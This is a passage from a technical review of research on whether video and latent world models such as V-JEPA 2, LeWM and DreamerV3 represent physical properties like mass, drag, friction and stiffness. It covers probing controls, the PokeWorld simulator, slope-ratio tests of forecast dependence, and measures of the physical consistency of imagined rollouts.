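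### Why a fixed camera hides the differences

Zhan and colleagues' main comparison has no untrained network as a control. Mehta and Baviskar (2026) showed in *CALIPER* that this control can completely change the conclusion. They tested V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and three encoders that process each frame separately (DINOv2 and two trained for robotics, VC-1 and R3M). They compared these with a network with random weights, raw pixels, and the differences between frames.

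In each simulated episode, a puck strikes a box of unknown mass and friction at 0.45 m/s and again at 0.75 m/s, and the video shows both slides in full. The video then shows a final strike at a new speed, but only up to contact. A linear readout must predict how far the box will slide after that strike. The box's appearance is unrelated to its mass or friction.

The task takes less physics than it might seem to. If a strike at speed V sends the box off at a speed proportional to V, the sliding distance is d = κV², where the constant κ depends on both mass and friction. One earlier slide is enough to predict the next:

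d_new = d_old · (V_new / V_old)²

A box that slid 5 cm after a strike at 0.45 m/s should slide 8.9 cm after one at 0.60 m/s. Predicting this doesn't require separating mass from friction, so the encoder only has to preserve the distance of the earlier slide. Mehta and Baviskar also think their readout relies on this distance.

They ran the task with a fixed camera and an otherwise empty table, and again with a new camera position, new lighting, a new floor colour and two other objects in every clip. They also used the readout to choose a strike speed for a given goal distance, then ran that strike in the simulator.

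| Representation | R², fixed scene | R², varied scene | Median miss, varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 mm |
| Frame differences | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 mm |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 mm |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 mm |
| VC-1 | 0.985 | 0.712 | 13.2 mm |
| R3M | 0.990 | 0.703 | 12.7 mm |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 13.5 mm |
| Random network | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 mm |

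In the fixed scene, the random network does almost as well as V-JEPA 2. When the camera doesn't move, each sliding distance produces its own pattern of pixels, and nearly any network preserves enough of that pattern for a linear readout to recover the distance. In the varied scene, the readout has to separate the box's movement from changes in the camera, and the random network's error is about as large as that of a readout that ignores the box (19.0 mm).

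Replacing the two earlier slides with those of a different box lowered every R² to about 0.5 in both scenes, roughly the same as using strike speed alone. This confirms that the readout uses the box's own history. But the random network also passes this control in the fixed scene, so the control doesn't show what an encoder has learned.

V-JEPA 2's lead in the varied scene is good evidence that its training helps, though simple frame differences come second. Mehta and Baviskar suspect that their camera changes were too small to obscure the moving box. DINOv2's low score is a concern for DINO-WM, which uses that encoder, but it may overstate the problem because the test compresses each clip into one vector. DINO-WM's predictor receives a vector for every patch and can compare positions more directly.

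Ordinary probe scores did not predict these results. When Mehta and Baviskar concatenated the random network's frame features instead of averaging them, the R² of a friction probe in the fixed scene rose from 0.36 to 0.67, but the network's predictions of sliding distance did not improve. They also erased from each representation the directions that let a linear probe read mass. For raw pixels, this lowered the R² of the predicted distance by 0.001 in the fixed scene and by 0.350 in the varied one. The fixed scene offers many other ways to recover the distance, because the box's position appears in the same coordinates in every frame.

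Some tests can't measure physical understanding. Mehta and Baviskar changed one property at a time, such as mass, in their earlier benchmark and measured how much an encoder's features changed. When they checked the simulator, they found that changing the property had almost no effect on the outcome in 13 of the 20 combinations of task and property. In two tasks the object simply fell, and mass does not affect free fall.

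### Impossible events

Much of V-JEPA's reputation for understanding physics comes from tests with impossible events. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave V-JEPA a surprise test like the one for LeWM, using pairs of videos in which one breaks a physical rule. They treated the video with the larger prediction error as V-JEPA's choice of the impossible one. Besides the 98 percent on IntPhys, V-JEPA was right for 66 percent of pairs on the GRASP benchmark and 62 percent on the InfLevel benchmark, compared with 50 percent by chance on both.

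In GRASP, a version of V-JEPA was right 98 percent of the time about whether an object has enough support, compared with 58 percent for untrained networks. For collisions, it was not significantly better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that the model may receive too few frames per second. Mass and restitution matter in collisions, so the test offers little evidence that V-JEPA represents either.

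Diffusion models may do as well as video encoders, or better. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the generation process backwards, from a real video to noise, and trained linear probes on the model's internal states to label single videos as possible or impossible. Average accuracy on IntPhys and InfLevel was 81 percent for the diffusion model WAN-1.3B and 71 percent for a V-JEPA 2 encoder. Probes on the compressed video that enters WAN's main network scored 50 percent, so the main network must produce the information.

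This result does not contradict Garrido and colleagues, who used V-JEPA's prediction errors and did not train a classifier. The comparison also averages over all layers, including the early ones, where Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 performs near chance.

The ranking can reverse with a different probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared V-JEPA with LTX-Video, another of the diffusion models that Esmati and colleagues tested. It used pairs of nearly identical videos and scored a pair as correct only if the probe labelled both videos correctly. With a linear probe on averaged features, LTX-Video scored 50 percent and V-JEPA 48. With an attention-based probe that could follow changes over time, V-JEPA scored 95 percent and LTX-Video 83. Claims that one training method teaches more physics than another therefore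 need results from several kinds of probe.

Detecting impossible events is a different task from estimating friction. A perfect detector of impossible events could accept both a 4 cm slide and a 17 cm slide without representing what makes them different. Estimating friction requires distinguishing among possible outcomes. The PhysVid oracle does this by fitting a parabola, without any rule that objects can't vanish.

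### Predicting before the motion

PhysVid's readouts estimate friction from videos in which the object has already slowed down, but a planner must predict how far a box will slide before pushing it. CALIPER tests this kind of prediction directly, and the high scores require the box's two earlier slides as input. Without them, V-JEPA 2's features of the final strike gave an R² of 0.47 in the varied scene, no better than the 0.51 from strike speed alone.

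These experiments also gave V-JEPA 2 whole clips, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC encodes single frames, four per second. The light box from the opening example slides for 0.34 seconds and the heavy one for 0.17, so the heavy box's whole slide can fall between two frames. The predictor could still compare where a box started and stopped, but its training clips last only four seconds, so two pushes of the same object would have to fit within that time. *IMPULSE* (2026) addresses the problem by having the robot make a few trial pushes before it predicts in V-JEPA 2's feature space.

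## An experiment with identical-looking objects

V-JEPA 2's features retain some evidence of friction, but that doesn't show whether a world model's own predictions depend on such a property. Tan and colleagues measured both what a model's features retain and what its predictions depend on, using PokeWorld, a simulation where a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The object's mass, drag and contact stiffness vary from episode to episode, but its appearance never changes. The simulator can also replay a scene with only one of these properties changed, which is hardly possible with real objects.

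### The simulator

The object's velocity v obeys

m dv/dt = f_c − γmv + f_w, with f_c = k · d^(3/2) n

where m is the mass, γ the drag coefficient, k the stiffness, d the depth to which finger and object overlap, n the direction of the contact and f_w the force from a wall. A light damping force also acts during contact. In each episode, m lies between 0.5 and 3, γ between 0.5 and 4 per second, and k between 500 and 6,000, all in the simulator's units.

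When nothing touches the object, its mass cancels and only drag affects how it slows. An object with starting speed v travels v(1 − e^(−γt))/γ in time t. At v = 1, the object with the least drag travels 0.66 units in 0.8 seconds, and the one with the most drag travels 0.24. Over a single control step of 0.05 seconds, they travel 0.049 and 0.045 units. The difference in distance is therefore about a hundred times larger after 16 steps than after one.

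Mass affects an object's motion during contact. An impulse that sets the lightest object moving at 0.6 sets the heaviest moving at 0.1. Stiffness hardly affects the motion. In a collision without damping, the peak force grows as k^(2/5), and the contact time shrinks by the same factor. The stiffest object therefore produces 2.7 times the peak force of the softest, but the contact lasts 1/2.7 as long, so the impulse is the same.

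At each control step, the simulator outputs a 64×64-pixel grayscale image, the finger's position and velocity, the force that the controller commands, and seven touch measurements. The touch measurements include the highest force within the step, because an average would not show the peak of a short impact.

The training data are 4,000 episodes of 64 steps each, or about three and a half hours of simulated pushing. The finger sometimes follows the object and keeps pushing it, sometimes strikes it and retreats, and sometimes drifts at random. In some episodes the object starts with a random velocity. The data therefore contain the pushes, impacts and free glides that reveal the hidden properties. The controller also commands forces instead of positions, so a heavy object visibly responds less to the same command.

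PokeWorld is still much simpler than a real table. It has two dimensions, one movable object, and drag but no friction. Its equation does not include rotation, so PokeWorld cannot test whether a model learns an object's centre of mass.

### What the observations reveal

Tan and colleagues measured recoverability with a small recurrent network that takes 16 steps (0.8 seconds) of observations and actions as input. It receives the object's path, extracted from the images, rather than the images themselves. The table gives the network's R² on new episodes, for windows that contain contact.

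| The estimator receives | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and actions | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Images, actions, finger and touch | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| True object state | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Touch makes the largest difference for stiffness, as expected from the collision formula. Drag is hard to estimate during contact, even from the object's true state, because the push and the drag both change the object's speed at the same time. On windows where the object only glides, the estimator recovers drag almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).

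Some world models exceed these scores, perhaps because the estimator receives only the object's path, not visible details such as how far the finger sinks into the object.

### Sensors as inputs and as targets

The world models resemble LeWM but are about a third of its size, with about five million parameters. An encoder turns each time step into a latent state. A transformer then combines the latent states and actions so far into one vector, the predictor state. Small output networks called heads use this vector to predict the latent states 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. SIGReg prevents collapse.

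The linear probes take the predictor state at the end of a 16-step history as their input. Unlike LeWM's latent states, which each encode a single frame, the predictor state can encode properties that only motion reveals.

Earlier multimodal models often differed in several ways at once, including which sensors they received and which they had to predict. To separate these two choices, Tan and colleagues trained six versions of the model with the same data, architecture and amount of computation. All six receive images and predict latent states. Some also receive the finger and touch measurements as input (marked F in the names below), and some also predict measurements 1 and 4 steps ahead (marked X).

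| Model | Extra inputs | Extra targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | none | none | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| VF | finger, touch | none | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| VXp | none | finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| VXt | none | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| VX | none | finger, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| VFX | finger, touch | finger, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| *Estimator, all sensors* | | | *0.71* | *0.41* | *0.78* |

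The stiffness results are the clearest. VF receives every touch measurement, and the estimator recovers stiffness from those measurements with an R² of 0.78, but a linear probe finds no stiffness in VF's predictor state. VXt never receives touch and must predict it from images and actions. Its stiffness readout has an R² of 0.43. Predicting the finger's motion instead of touch does not have this effect. The conditional-mean argument explains this difference.

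A further experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues lowered the weight of contact frames in VFX's touch loss from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, without changing the data. The stiffness readout fell from 0.50 to 0.37, 0.12 and about zero. The mass readout fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, so the change mainly removed information about stiffness, the one property that depended on those frames.

Mass is only partly readable in every version. The models without extra inputs reach between 0.13 and 0.26, compared with 0.41 for the estimator with images and actions, and VFX reaches 0.29, compared with the estimator's 0.71. For drag, no model exceeds 0.14. The estimator reaches 0.41 with all sensors but only 0.14 with images and actions, which is the appropriate reference for the image-only models, and VX nearly matches it. Much of the image-only models' low drag readout on contact windows may therefore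 come from a lack of evidence in the observations.

The networks are large enough to represent all three properties. When Tan and colleagues trained the same architecture with the true values as additional labels, the readouts rose to 0.73 for mass, 0.46 for drag and 0.92 for stiffness. Nonlinear probes recovered no more from the original models than linear ones did, so the models probably did not store the information in a form that linear probes miss. Both results suggest that the training objective limits what the models represent.

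Predicting images instead of latent states doesn't make these properties easier to read out. When Tan and colleagues trained models to reconstruct future frames in an earlier version of the paper, the readout for drag was still only 0.03 to 0.08. The readout for stiffness was again about zero without a touch target and much higher, at 0.61, with one.

In the same version, the readouts also depended on which events the training data contained. When the data consisted almost entirely of glides, VFX's readout fell from 0.50 to 0.05 for stiffness and from 0.29 to 0.11 for mass. A strong SIGReg penalty, which constrains the shape of the latent distribution, can also make physical properties harder to read. VFX's stiffness readout was 0.50 with a penalty weight of 0.02, but only 0.24 with LeWM's default of 0.1.

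### Predicting further ahead

To test whether predicting further ahead than LeWM helps, Tan and colleagues trained image-only models that differed only in their prediction heads. They measured how well probes recovered the object's position from a frame's latent state and the object's velocity from the predictor state. The table gives R² for two weights λ of the SIGReg penalty.

| Prediction heads | Position, λ = 0.1 | Velocity, λ = 0.1 | Position, λ = 0.02 | Velocity, λ = 0.02 |
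|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, next step | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| One, next step, with the next action | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Three, next step, with the next action | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Three, at 1, 4 and 16 steps | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The two middle rows are controls. The basic next-step head might have done poorly because it does not receive the action that produces the next frame, but supplying that action changed little. The long-horizon heads might have done better because using three heads gives prediction more weight relative to SIGReg. Three next-step heads with the same total weight improved the position readout, though the result varied widely between training runs at λ = 0.1. They were still clearly worse than the long-horizon heads, especially for velocity. Models that also received the difference between successive frames showed the same pattern,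 and longer horizons raised their velocity readout from 0.40 to 0.78.

A position readout of 0.05 means that the latent state contains almost no information about the object's position. Similarly, LeWM's encoder left out the red ball in the two-ball world. An object moves so little in 0.05 seconds that a model can predict the next frame fairly well without tracking it. After 16 steps, the object may have crossed much of the arena.

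Next-step training sometimes works, as LeWM represents positions well on Push-T. Its frames there are five simulator steps apart, so objects have more time to move between them. The time a prediction covers probably matters more than the number of model steps.

### The slope ratio

Tan and colleagues call their measure of forecast dependence the slope ratio. They collect a model's forecasts ŷ of some physical quantity, such as how far the object will move, together with the true outcomes y from the simulator. They then fit each as a weighted sum of the property θ, the starting state and the other hidden properties. If β(ŷ|θ) is the weight of θ in the fit to the forecasts and β(y|θ) its weight in the fit to the outcomes, the slope ratio is

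S = β(ŷ|θ) / β(y|θ)

Both fits include the starting state and the other properties to prevent a misleading result. For example, if light objects tend to move faster at the start of the test, a model that only extrapolates visible speed would predict longer paths for them, and its forecasts would seem to depend on mass. Including the starting speed keeps this effect out of the weight that the fit gives to mass.

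The test has two versions. In the first, the model predicts the outcome of the actions the robot took. In the second, the simulator applies two prescribed action sequences from the same state, and the test compares the predicted difference between their outcomes with the true difference. The second version is closer to planning, because a planner has to compare actions it has not yet taken.

Forecasts can be wrong even when the slope ratio S is 1. Suppose that two objects glide 40 and 20 cm, and the model predicts 30 and 10 cm. The model predicts the 20 cm difference correctly, so S is 1, but both forecasts are 10 cm too short. The slope ratio measures only how strongly the forecasts respond to a property, so constant error needs a separate measurement.

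### Glides that follow drag

On pure glides, the distances VFX forecasts over 16 steps shrink as drag increases at almost exactly the true rate (a slope ratio of 1.04), although they are too short on average. A planner using this model to compare gliding objects would rank them correctly by how far they will travel.

The result contrasts with VFX's drag readout of 0.12, but that figure comes from contact windows. On the glides, a linear probe reads drag much better, though still well below the estimator's 0.99. There is still a gap between how well a probe reads drag and how well the predictor accounts for it, but it is smaller than the two headline numbers suggest. The gap may exist because the predictor never computes the drag coefficient. The last few positions show the fraction by which the object's steps are shrinking, and continuing that pattern is enough to forecast the glide.

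An earlier version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion about drag by comparing forecast errors. VFX's glide forecasts had an error of 0.098, while a formula that assumed the median drag for every object had an error of about 0.05. Tan and colleagues inferred that the model's forecasts contained no information about the individual object's drag. But a model that responds correctly to drag can also have a larger error than the formula if every forecast is too short. The slope ratio distinguishes a failure to respond to drag from forecasts that are too short overall, which the error test can't do.

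### Readable properties and wrong forecasts

In the opposite case, Tan and colleagues trained a model with additional targets, chosen so that each hidden property enters them linearly. For example, the logarithm of a gliding object's speed falls by γ times the step length at each step. Training a model to predict such quantities strongly favors representations from which a linear probe can read the property.

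As intended, the targets let a probe recover the drag coefficient almost perfectly from this model's predictor state on the same glides as before. But the model wrongly predicted longer glides for objects with more drag, so a planner that used its forecasts would push a high-drag object too gently.

A more systematic comparison used three models. All three received the object's true position and velocity along with the images, so errors in locating the object could not explain a weak result. One was a baseline with VFX's inputs and targets, one had the additional linear targets, and one received the true mass, drag and stiffness as input. Each test began just before the property would affect the object's motion. For mass, the finger pushed an object at rest. For stiffness, it struck the object in the fourth frame, and for drag, it released an object it had been pushing.

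With the additional targets, all three properties became easier to read at the start of these tests, but the forecasts improved much less. The predicted effect of a push depended on mass about a quarter as strongly as the true effect did. This dependence was more than twice as strong in the model that received the true mass. The error in the predicted effect did not fall. After the finger let go, the forecast barely depended on drag.

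Stiffness was the exception, as it did affect the forecasts. The stiffness test uses peak contact force, which these models are already trained to predict. Stiffness therefore already affected a quantity in the loss, while the effect of mass on a push reached the loss only through the latent state many steps later.

The simulator gave these three models the position and velocity that an image-only model would first have to infer, so their results may be too optimistic for a robot with only a camera. Even with this information, their forecasts of mass effects were weak.

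### The loss of the prediction head

These weak responses could come from either the predictor state or the head that turns it into a forecast. To separate the two, Tan and colleagues froze the predictors and trained new heads for the push test. Each head received the predictor state, the current state of the object and finger, and the planned actions. All the heads were trained on the same samples, and only the loss differed.

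One loss was the usual squared distance between the predicted and true latent states after 16 steps. The other concerned only the effect of the actions. For each starting state, the simulator applied two action sequences, A₀ and A₁. A fixed probe converted the head's two predicted latent states into displacements of the object, d̂₀ and d̂₁, and the loss was

((d̂₁ − d̂₀) − (d₁ − d₀))²

where d₀ and d₁ are the true displacements. The first loss covers everything in the latent state, so the object's displacement is only one contribution among many. The second loss contains nothing else.

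The results are errors relative to the size of the true effects. With Δy for the true difference between two outcomes and Δŷ for the predicted one, the relative error is

E = Σ(Δŷ − Δy)² / ΣΔy²

A model that predicts no effect has an error of 1. On the predictor with the additional linear targets, a head trained with the usual loss had an error of 0.34, and one trained with the effect loss had an error of 0.19. The typical mistake was therefore 58 percent of the size of the typical effect with the usual loss and 44 percent with the effect loss. The head trained with the effect loss came close to a supervised model that knew the true properties. Giving the true properties to a head trained with the usual loss hardly helped.

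Tan and colleagues conclude that the head's objective limits the accuracy of predicted action effects more than the representation's content does. The evidence supports this for overall accuracy but is weaker for mass. On the baseline predictor, the effect loss lowered the error by almost the same amount, from 0.33 to 0.19, but the slope ratio for mass was only 0.06. A head can therefore learn to predict the effects of pushes much better, perhaps by representing more precisely when and where the finger makes contact, and still predict nearly the same motion for light and heavy objects.

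This also means a low prediction error cannot replace the slope ratio. A planner with the improved head would probably do better on average across many objects, but it would still push two identical-looking objects almost equally hard.

### Changing the property inside the network

The slope ratio compares forecasts across episodes, so it doesn't identify which internal numbers produce the response. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, changed such numbers directly in a network they had trained to predict a pendulum's next state from its current angle and velocity. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's hidden activations with an R² of 1.00.

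The probe's weights define a direction û in the space of activations. For a pair of pendulum states, Liao and Cao replaced the component of one state's activations h along this direction with the component from the other state's activations h′:

h_new = h + û(û · h′ − û · h)

They then let the network finish its calculation and checked whether the output changed in line with the difference in energy. For the next-state prediction, the correlation was −0.01, no higher than with a random direction. They also trained a new output on the same frozen activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends only on its energy. With this output, the same replacement gave a correlation of 0.97.

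So a probe can read the energy almost perfectly from the network's activations, but the network's next-state prediction does not depend on the direction the probe uses. The angle and velocity already determine the next state, so the network can predict it without computing the energy. A hidden mass is different because the current positions and velocities do not determine it, and predicting the effect of a push well requires the mass.

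The method can also miss a property that a model uses. Liao and Cao acknowledge that a network may store the same quantity in several directions, so overwriting one leaves the other copies intact. V-JEPA 2 seems to store direction of motion this way. The two tests complement each other because the replacement test locates a cause inside the network, while the slope ratio shows whether the forecasts respond by the right amount.

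A result from robot manipulation supports the same conclusion. In *JEPA-x*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training a LeWM-style model to output physical state made that state easier to read from the model but did not improve its forecasts or its success at control.

### Pairing episodes in PokeWorld

*Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (Dai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses PokeWorld to study how training determines which property becomes readable. The models compress an earlier episode into a context vector and use it to predict a new episode. During training, the context vectors of two related episodes have to be similar. This requires information about which episodes are related, but no numerical values for mass or drag.

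The choice of pairs had a large effect on the readout. When paired episodes had the same mass but could differ in drag, the readout was 0.527 for mass and 0.308 for drag. When they had the same mass and drag, the readout for drag rose to 0.925 and the readout for mass fell to 0.071, although mass was still the same within every pair. Dai and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear model, in which a small context vector keeps the features that best combine usefulness for prediction with agreement within pairs, so drag can displace mass from the vector once it also agrees within pairs.

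These readouts are not comparable with those of Tan and colleagues, because the probes use an average over several episodes with the same object physics, which removes much of the noise in a single 16-step history.

The prediction network relied more on whichever property was easier to read from the context vector. When only the context vector changed, a fixed network's forecasts responded more strongly to mass after the first kind of training and to drag after the second. But in all five PokeWorld runs that Dai and colleagues evaluated, a network without the context vector had a lower error. In another of their simulated worlds, where a spring connects two balls, the context lowered the error by 7.9 percent. A model may therefore represent a property and respond to it without predicting better, particularly if the current motion already contains most of the useful evidence.

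### Planning in PokeWorld

An earlier version of the paper by Tan and colleagues also includes a planning test, in which the finger has to push the object into a goal region. Every model had the same planner, search budget and environment.

| Controller | Goal reached |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 1% |
| V | 20% |
| VXt | 38% |
| VXp | 44% |
| VFX | 57% |

The ranking does not follow the stiffness readout. Stiffness can't be read out from VXp's predictor state, but VXp plans slightly better than VXt, whose stiffness readout is above 0.4. Both models represent the object's position better than V does. The planner also replans every four steps, and with such frequent corrections it can reach a position without information about stiffness. Tan and colleagues suggest tasks with a limit on force instead, where a planner would have to predict how hard an object pushes back.

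### Real robot recordings

To check the effect of inputs and targets outside the simulator, Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of model on RH20T, a dataset of real manipulation recordings. It contains camera images, arm positions and force readings from a sensor at the robot's wrist. They used 896 episodes from one robot arm and 4,258 from another.

The main test was whether a probe could recover the current force from a model that received it as input. The probe's R² was 0.88 when the model also had to predict future force, and below zero when it did not. On an untrained network, the R² was 0.91, because the network passed much of its input through unchanged.

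Training without a force target removed force information that the untrained network had preserved, and adding the target prevented this loss. The 0.88 is no better than the untrained network's score, so it does not show that training improved the force estimate. The loss without a target matches the PokeWorld result for VF, which received touch input but from which stiffness could not be read.

Predicting future force is a better test of learning, because a network cannot do it by copying its input. In the earlier version of the paper, the model with force as both input and target predicted force 0.4 seconds ahead more accurately than assuming it stays constant. On new tasks, its score rose from 0.39 with 800 training episodes to 0.51 with all 4,258. A model with only camera images as input never beat the constant-force assumption, however many episodes it trained on. In PokeWorld, adding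 a touch target was enough to make stiffness readable from an image-only model, but such a target cannot help if the camera shows too little of the contact.

The recordings cannot show whether the models learned mass, friction or stiffness, because RH20T contains no measurements of these properties. Force is a sensor reading that changes from moment to moment, and a model can retain it more easily than it can infer a fixed property from its effects. Ten measurements per second is also too slow to capture most of the short force peak that would distinguish a stiff object from a soft one. A direct test would need recordings of many objects with known and varied properties, and sensors fast enough to capture their impacts.

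## Comparing imagined motion with mechanics

Computing PokeWorld's slope ratio requires a simulator that can replay a scene with one property changed. In other tests, researchers examine the imagined motion itself. They use a decoder or probe to convert the latent states of a rollout into positions and velocities, then compare these with a law of mechanics or with the true motion in a simulator.

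The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a box starts sliding at 1 m/s on the table, where the friction coefficient is 0.3, and the model imagines it losing 1.5 m/s every second. The rollout is consistent with the law of sliding friction because the deceleration is constant, but it implies a friction coefficient about half the true value. The imagined box therefore slides 33 cm instead of 17 cm, and only the comparison with the simulator reveals the error.

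Rollouts can drift from the simulator even when the model doesn't have to infer anything from images. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave several networks the complete state of simple simulated scenes, including velocities. After ten true steps, each network predicted the next 90 from the actions alone. For an object moving in a circle, the mean squared error was 0.82 for DreamerV3's recurrent network and 0.0012 for MoSim, a network that learns rates of change. But MoSim's error grew exponentially in longer rollouts. We can't tell from these errors which part of the physics a model is missing.

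### The kinematic-consistency error

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, propose that the missing part is the forces. A kinematic prediction continues a motion from its position, velocity and acceleration. A dynamic prediction also accounts for what produces the motion, such as mass, friction and contact. To test which kind a model makes, they define the imagined kinematic-consistency error:

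iKCE = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − kin(x̂ₜ)‖²

Here x̂ₜ is the imagined state at step t, T is the number of steps, and kin is a simple rule for continuing the motion. In the main experiment, the state consists of a body's height z and vertical velocity v. The rule assumes constant velocity, so at each step it adds vΔt to z and leaves v unchanged, with a Δt of 0.025 seconds.

Schäfer and colleagues applied this to DreamerV3 on walker-walk, a task in which a simulated two-legged figure must walk. The model received body measurements instead of images. They compared 20 imagined rollouts with 20 real ones in the simulator, using the same trained policy for both.

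| Rollout length | Real motion | Imagined motion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 0.000042 | 0.0077 | about 180 |
| 64 steps | 0.000086 | 0.0026 | about 30 |

A high iKCE does not by itself indicate bad physics. A falling ball gains 0.245 m/s in each step, so even a perfect simulation would score 0.06, while a model that always continued at constant velocity would score zero. The ratio of 180 therefore shows that DreamerV3's imagined motion differs from real walking, but not that it is kinematic. Schäfer and colleagues make the same point and base their claim on how the error changes with friction.

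The timing of the error is more informative. In real walking, the error spikes when a foot strikes the ground, and the spikes move when friction changes. The imagined error has one burst in the first step or two, followed by a smooth tail. Multiplying the averages by the number of steps suggests that about three quarters of the imagined error over 64 steps arises in the first 16. The imagined walker's height and velocity do not show the footfalls that account for most of the real error.

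### The friction sweep

Schäfer and colleagues then multiplied the simulator's friction by 13 factors between 0.1 and 1.7. The policy had trained only at normal friction, where it earned a reward of about 650 in this test. It earned less than half of that at a factor of 0.2, and about 200 at 0.1. Over 64 steps, the imagined error showed no trend with friction, while the real error was higher at low friction.

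To measure the trend, they fitted a line to log error against log friction. They also trained a second model and policy on episodes with friction factors from the whole range. The table gives the slopes, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Rollouts | Trained at normal friction | Trained at varied friction |
|---|---|---|
| Real | −0.220 (−0.301 to −0.142) | −0.114 (−0.201 to −0.024) |
| Imagined | −0.009 (−0.096 to 0.082) | −0.026 (−0.123 to 0.076) |

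A slope of −0.22 means the error rises by about 66 percent when friction falls to a tenth. The paper gives 25 percent, but that is the rise when friction falls by a factor of 2.7. Two more models trained at normal friction also had slopes close to zero.

The flat result for the first model is expected, since it had encountered only one level of friction and could not have learned the effects of slippery ground. The fall in reward is also weak evidence about the world model, because reward did not collapse anywhere in the range for the policy trained at varied friction.

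The second model is the better test, but it may have had too little evidence. It received five observations covering 125 milliseconds, less than one cycle of the walker's gait. Over the first eight steps, even the real error did not depend on friction (the slope was 0.012). If the observations contained no information about friction, the best the model could do was predict the same motion for every surface. Schäfer and colleagues suggest repeating the test with up to 64 observed steps, which would show whether the model can use the evidence when it has it. The statistical evidence is also weaker for this model, because the difference between the real and imagined slopes is −0.087, with an interval from −0.211 to 0.049, so it could be zero.

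Part of the flatness may come from the measure. iKCE reduces a rollout to the average size of its departures from constant velocity, so different motions can have the same score. For example, the score based on height would not change if the imagined walker slipped backwards but bobbed up and down as before. Schäfer and colleagues got the same pattern with joint angles instead of height. When they added noise to the joint readings, the imagined error rose, so the measure does respond to some changes. But unlike PokeWorld's forecast dependence, it doesn't compare the imagined position with the true one at the same friction.

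The experiment therefore shows that this DreamerV3 does not adapt its imagined walking to friction after observing for an eighth of a second. It does not show whether the model could adapt after a few full strides.

A motion can also be predicted very accurately by continuing it, as long as the physics stays the same. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on planetary orbits. With a long history as input, the networks fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued it. With a short history, they represented the gravitational force instead. Gravity had the same strength in every orbit, so two positions were enough to compute the next one. A short history would not necessarily help with friction, because estimating an unknown friction coefficient takes more of the past.

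### An energy-like quantity

A pendulum without friction allows a stricter check, because its energy should not change at all. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained three DreamerV3 world models on 204 short videos of a freely swinging pendulum, without labels, rewards or pushes. Bao then searched each model's recurrent state for a quantity C that stays constant within a video but differs between videos. The candidates were polynomials in 12 coordinates of the state, and the score was

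ratio(C) = average variance of C within a video / total variance of C

which is 0 for a perfectly conserved quantity. Dividing by the total variance excludes trivial answers such as C = 0. If energy is conserved then so is its square, so Bao used a second criterion, based on how the model's own state moves, to choose among the best candidates. The quantities this search found had correlations of 0.967 to 0.975 with the true energy, although the search never used the pendulum's angle, speed or energy.

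The same search on six untrained models with random weights gave correlations from 0.17 to 0.91, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that the trained models learned about energy. Four of the six passed 0.7, the threshold Bao took from earlier work. A random recurrent network can preserve enough of the video to determine the angle and the speed. Energy is practically the only quantity you can compute from them that stays constant during a swing, so a search for constants tends to find it whether or not training taught the model anything. All three trained models scored higher than every untrained one, which suggests that training made high scores more consistent, but there were few models.

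Bao's other control used a damped pendulum, which always comes to rest in the same position, so no continuous quantity can stay constant along every path and still differ between paths. The search found no such quantity in models trained on damped videos. Their best ratio on held-out data was at least 0.98, compared with at most 0.012 for the undamped models. The search therefore does not find a constant in every trained model. The damped models may still contain information about energy, because a steadily falling energy would not count as a constant.

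The undamped models kept C nearly constant while they received real frames, but it drifted once they had to imagine the rest. Bao corrected the latent coordinates z after each imagined step:

z ← z − α(C(z) − C₀) ∇C / ‖∇C‖²

C₀ is the value at the start, the gradient ∇C gives the direction in which C changes fastest, and α is roughly the share of the drift to remove. If C has drifted from 10 to 10.5, a correction with α = 0.4 brings it to about 10.3. With α = 0.4, the image error over 50 steps fell by 2.9 to 3.5 percent in the three models. Holding randomly chosen polynomials constant instead raised the error by a median of 54 percent.

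So the models contained a quantity close to energy, but their rollouts didn't conserve it. The gain from the correction is small, though, and less specific than the median suggests. In one of the three models, seven of the 20 random constraints also reduced the error, one by 22 percent. Bao also fitted C on the same videos used to measure the improvement. Most of the error must have other causes, since a pendulum with exactly the right energy can still be at the wrong point in its swing. The experiment also didn't test hidden properties, because the pendulum's mass and length were the same in every video.

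### Rollouts that contract

Rollouts can also lose the differences between their starting states. *LeHami* explains how this happens when a predictor trains on short clips. If each step shrinks the distances between latent states by 1 percent, 92 percent of the original distance remains after eight steps, which barely affects the training loss, but only about 60 percent remains after 50. Squared error favors this shrinkage because averaging predictions lowers the error, as with the 10.6 cm slide for both boxes.

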